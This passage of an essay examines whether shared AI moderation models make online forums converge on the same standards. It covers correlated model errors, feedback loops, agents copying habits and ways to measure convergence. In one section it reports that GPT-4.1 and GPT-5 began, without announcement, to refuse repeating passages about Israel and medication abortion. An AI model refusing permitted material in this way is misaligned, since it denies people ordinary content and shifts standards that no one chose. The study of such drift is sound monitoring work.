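Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model. Each copy held an opinion taken from r/changemyview, for example on whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, another copy playing an expert read everyone's opinions and announced a summary, and the others revised their views according to how much they had been told to trust it. On all four topics, opinions converged towards one end of a scale from 0 to 1. In one run, views that had started in two camps, averaging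 near the middle, ended up around 0.9.

Copies of one model unsurprisingly converge when someone instructs them to defer to the same authority. It is more interesting that they ended at extremes, because one might have expected a summary to pull everyone to the middle. But the simulation included no people and no new evidence about the topics, whereas real people can talk to each other and follow the news.

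The third part of the study used real conversations from WildChat, a collection of messages that about 167,000 people sent to ChatGPT through another website over a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in these messages and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts grouped under more general ones. They calculated "lineage diversity", which depends on the size of the smallest branch that contains two randomly chosen concepts. The score ranges from 0, when the concepts are all the same, to 1, when they are unrelated. If a tree has a million concepts and every pair fits within a branch of a thousand, the score is 0.5.

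The main analysis covered concepts about morality, politics or religion. Over the year, their diversity fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users, which is mixed support for the prediction that diversity declines over time. The researchers could study three occasions when the website switched to a newer version of either model, and the trend bent downwards each time. Other measures of diversity gave less consistent results for the last GPT-3.5 switch. Among the most active 1 percent of users, version changes were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two of those results were statistically significant.

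A new version might narrow the range of topics without any feedback loop, for example by being better at one popular task and attracting more people who want help with it. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why the drops occurred, and they call for randomised experiments. They also measured what people wrote about, not what people believed, and someone can stop asking a chatbot about religion while keeping the same religious beliefs.

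### Three forums and one mistake

The loop takes time to develop, but a shared model can cause harm on its first day by making the same mistake everywhere. Suppose three forums each wrongly reject 5 percent of acceptable writers. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three reject the same writer is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0125 percent. If they share a model that makes the same error in each forum, the chance is 5 percent, which is 400 times as high. For 10,000 acceptable writers, the results would be:

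| | Independent errors | One shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Writers each forum wrongly rejects | 500 | 500 |
| Writers rejected by at least one forum | about 1,426 | 500 |
| Writers rejected by all three | about 1 | 500 |

Under the shared model, more than 900 people avoid a rejection, but every forum rejects another 500. A moderator who checked the error rate of a single forum would see no difference.

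Algorithmic monoculture is the use of one algorithm for all decisions of a certain type. Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised the problem in 2021. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), they showed that a shared system can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than a collection of less consistent judges would.

Raghavan has since co-written a partial defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), which argues that the usual objection fails for hiring. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people end up without a job whether or not the firms use the same algorithm, because a firm that loses its first choice takes the next person on its list. Hedden and Raghavan concede that if firms hired everyone above a fixed score, more people would get a job when the algorithms differ. They consider this case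 unrealistic for employment, since it assumes that using different algorithms creates jobs.

It is realistic for forums, which have no fixed number of places, so rejecting one member's comment in three forums does not make room for somebody else's. Hedden and Raghavan also argue that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when it comes from one algorithm, and this does apply to forums. If a shared model mistakes a dialect for abuse, one correction could help the dialect's speakers in every forum that uses the model.

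### Whether different models make different mistakes

Using several companies' models would help only if they failed on different posts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. As forums switch to better models, each model will probably make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes may be common to all of them.

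Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, found a similar pattern in hate speech detection when they gave 3,728 test sentences to four models from different Chinese companies. All four models were wrong on 26 sentences, compared with about 2.7 expected if they had erred independently. But 24 of the 26 were insults or threats, such as "You are human garbage," that the benchmark does not count as hate speech because they target individuals or groups without legal protection. Most forums would want to remove such comments anyway, so the errors may reflect a shared, broader definition of hate more than a shared defect. That definition would still be a problem for a forum that bans hate speech but allows harsh personal insults.

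*Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested models on slurs reclaimed by the groups they once targeted and found large differences between systems. The paper argues that the models' mistakes disproportionately burden Black users. A forum's choice of model therefore matters for these posts, even if a moderator has no obvious way to know which will do best.

Some of the variation in models' moderation decisions is arbitrary. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained copies of older, smaller language models to detect toxic comments, changing only the random numbers that training starts from. The copies were about equally accurate overall, but the decision on about 30 percent of comments depended on which copy judged them. These included some comments on which the human raters had all agreed. If every forum used the same copy, they would all enforce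 the same arbitrary decisions.

Hedden and Raghavan attribute one proposed remedy to the philosopher Kathleen Creel: each organisation could add some randomness to its decisions, so that people who miss out in one place have a chance elsewhere. However, *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) cites research showing that users strongly dislike deliberate randomness. Sending borderline posts to each forum's own moderators would also vary the decisions, and moderators could at least give reasons for theirs.

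### Removals that teach the next model

Moderation could also create a loop like the one Qiu and colleagues describe. Developers train language models partly on text from public forums, which probably lacks comments that software removed immediately. A later model would have fewer examples of the kinds of comments an earlier one removed, and might be more likely to treat them as unusual and suspicious. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) notes that unusual material similarly becomes rarer when researchers repeatedly train models on other models' output.

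A shorter version of the loop could develop inside a single community. Models match moderators' decisions better when they are given examples of how the community handled similar comments, but the software may have made most of those past decisions itself. For example, a baking forum's model might start removing posts that mention prices because it classifies them as advertisements. If few authors complain, the forum's records could contain 300 such removals a year later. The model would then treat them as evidence that members don't want prices mentioned, even though all 300 came from its own guess.

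This example is hypothetical, and the effect may be small. A forum could prevent most of it by recording who made each decision and showing the model only decisions that a person made or reviewed.

### Rules and moderators that adapt to the software

Neumann and colleagues expect moderators to phrase rules to suit the model and to lose practice in judging hard cases. Either change would make it harder for a community to notice that the model's standard had replaced its own. For example, a moderator who hasn't reviewed a borderline joke in two years may not realise that the model's threshold for removing one differs from the community's.

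How much communities converge probably depends on how much they leave to the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that programmers who use AI coding assistants still varied in their general approaches to a problem but became more alike in details of style and implementation. The paper concludes that choices converge on the model's defaults when people delegate them and stay diverse otherwise.

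A rule such as "be civil" leaves almost all of the interpretation to the model. Ten thousand forums could adopt that rule, each meaning something slightly different, and the model would apply its own definition in all of them. A rule that permits swearing but forbids insults to other members leaves less to interpret. Enforcement practices could converge too. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025) describes how moderators with the same goals now often use quite different combinations of actions, and warns that centralised moderation could impose uniform standards on communities with different needs.

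### Agents that copy useless habits

A model would be less likely to override local differences if it could learn a community's unwritten norms by watching. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested this in October with small groups of agents that discussed difficult exam questions. A newcomer had to work out a hidden norm that two established agents followed. The established agents replied only "No response" unless the newcomer complied, in which case they shared their reasoning, which helped it answer correctly.

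The 48 norms were deliberately silly so that no model could have learned them in training. One required a star emoji in every message, and another the invented word "plok" in place of "therefore". A newcomer that could only look back at earlier discussions mostly failed to learn them. It did much better with an extra component that edited its messages to fit the norm, though results varied widely. Agents followed norms that called for a small insertion, such as a symbol, about 61 percent of the time, but followed norms that required using a word an exact number of times only 17 percent of the time.

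The researchers then gave the established agents personal habits that nobody enforced. One might always write in lower case, for example, while the real norm was to include a smiley. The newcomers copied the habits along with the norm, and those that followed the norm best also copied the habits most. Components designed to focus on which messages the group had punished reduced the copying somewhat but did not stop it.

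A final test made copying a disadvantage. Newcomers had to keep each message under 200 words, but the other agents' habits, such as opening with a 14-line sonnet, used up a lot of that space. Both the newcomer and its editing component knew about the limit. Children in comparable experiments copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside, but Wynn and colleagues conclude that the agents kept copying, since the agents' accuracy and compliance with the norm fell sharply, by more than half for the strongest model. Continued copying is the most likely explanation for the drop, though a word limit might also make some norms harder to follow.

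The newcomer was a very small model, and the strongest model that edited its messages, Gemma 4 31B, is well below the best available. A larger model might distinguish norms from habits more reliably. But a moderator that confuses the two could enforce a habit as a rule. If members of a forum happen to write long answers, for example, it might remove a short one that everybody would have welcomed. Kim and colleagues report that models following written instructions handle nearly universal violations, such as hate speech, better than violations of rules specific to one community.

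### Why a community might still change course

The best argument against lock-in is that moderators can edit a written rule in a minute. If a forum decides to allow political jokes, its moderators can delete the sentence that bans them and check whether the agent leaves the next one up.

Being able to edit a rule is not always enough, though. Members could also edit Wikipedia's policies in a minute, yet newer editors found it increasingly hard to make changes that lasted. A model may also not apply the new text as intended. Two of Wang and Song's models often missed hateful sentences about women while catching identical sentences about other groups. One classed "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Wang and Song then added a definition that listed sex as a protected characteristic. The worse model's excess miss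 rate for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 percentage points, a change that could be due to chance.

The definition did not mention immigration status, and the same model began to miss more hateful sentences about immigrants because they were "not listed". The researchers had not wanted this effect. A written rule can therefore change a model's decisions without giving the people who wrote it control over them. Moderators would have to test each edit on real posts to see its effect.

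Communities can also give one model different instructions. Models adjust to the community named in a prompt, and *Linguistic Monoculture* shows in a theoretical analysis that a personalised model can preserve differences that a uniform one would erase. But Qiu and colleagues argue that personalisation replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones, and that the loop they describe can entrench beliefs in a group of any size. For forums, many small echo chambers would still be better than one large one, because someone who disliked one could move to another.

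Leaving is the remedy members control most directly. It works well when the next forum has different standards, but badly when both forums use the same model and it has misjudged the member's dialect or sense of humour. Forums that run their own software, such as the volunteer-hosted ones on Lemmy, are the most likely to offer a real alternative. But a small forum may lack the members or archives that made the old one worth joining, so people may put up with a moderator they dislike.

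### Whether drift answers the worry

Companies often change their models, as the version differences in the Moltbook research showed, so a model's standards are unlikely to stay fixed for decades. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) tracked such changes by asking several models every two weeks to repeat Wikipedia passages about 421 social issues and recording the refusals. Without any announcement from OpenAI, GPT-4.1 began to refuse much more material about Israel in August 2025, and GPT-5 began to refuse passages about medication abortion in early September.

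The models were refusing to repeat a text, and they might have decided differently about whether to remove a post. Still, the study shows that a model's treatment of a controversial subject can change within weeks. That counts against a strong form of lock-in, at least while companies keep competing and replacing their models.

A weaker worry remains about who can change a standard. Suppose a thousand forums ban political posts, and an update leads their shared model to treat every mention of abortion medication as political. Standards have changed in all thousand forums, but no member chose the change, and the moderators of one forum may be unable to reverse it. If members had spent months persuading moderators to allow such posts, the update would have undone their work overnight. The forums would still be as similar to one another as before.

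Updates may even contribute to lock-in. In the loop Qiu and colleagues describe, each new version is trained on data from people the previous version influenced, and the WildChat trends bent downwards when new versions arrived. Drift would be more reassuring if communities could choose when to accept an update, test it on their own past decisions and keep the old version if they preferred it.

### How to detect convergence

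Researchers could look for convergence between communities before it becomes hard to reverse. Several existing studies provide a method and a figure to compare with:

| What to measure | Sign of convergence | Existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that several forums' systems all wrongly reject | Many more than independent errors would produce | Wang and Song found 26 shared errors where they expected 2.7 |
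| Whether one forum's removals predict another's | Classifiers trained on different forums agree more over time | The 2018 study of 100 subreddits' deleted comments |
| The wording of rules | More rules appear in several forums | The 3 percent of subreddit rules that were shared word for word in 2018 |
| The range of subjects people discuss | Lineage diversity falls across forums taken together | Qiu and colleagues' analysis of WildChat |

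Comparing the reasons that systems give would also help. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave several models the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky and recorded which rules they cited. The models usually reached the same decision and cited similar rules for it. When they disagreed, they tended to cite different rules. If models from different companies increasingly cited the same few rules and ignored the rest of a policy, a forum would gain little by switching between them.

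Without a comparison group, none of these measures would show why subreddits became more alike. The cause might be that the same people moderate several of them, or that Reddit tightened its sitewide policy. Reddit is releasing Rules Hub gradually, so if it chose at random which established subreddits got the tool first, researchers could check whether those subreddits became more alike than the ones still waiting.

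Communities may converge on a standard because they all like it, so convergence alone does not show lock-in. To test for lock-in, a community could vote to change a rule and have people judge a sample of posts from before and after the change under the new wording. If members voted to allow sarcasm but the model still removed half of the sarcastic comments a month later, they would know that editing the rule was not enough.
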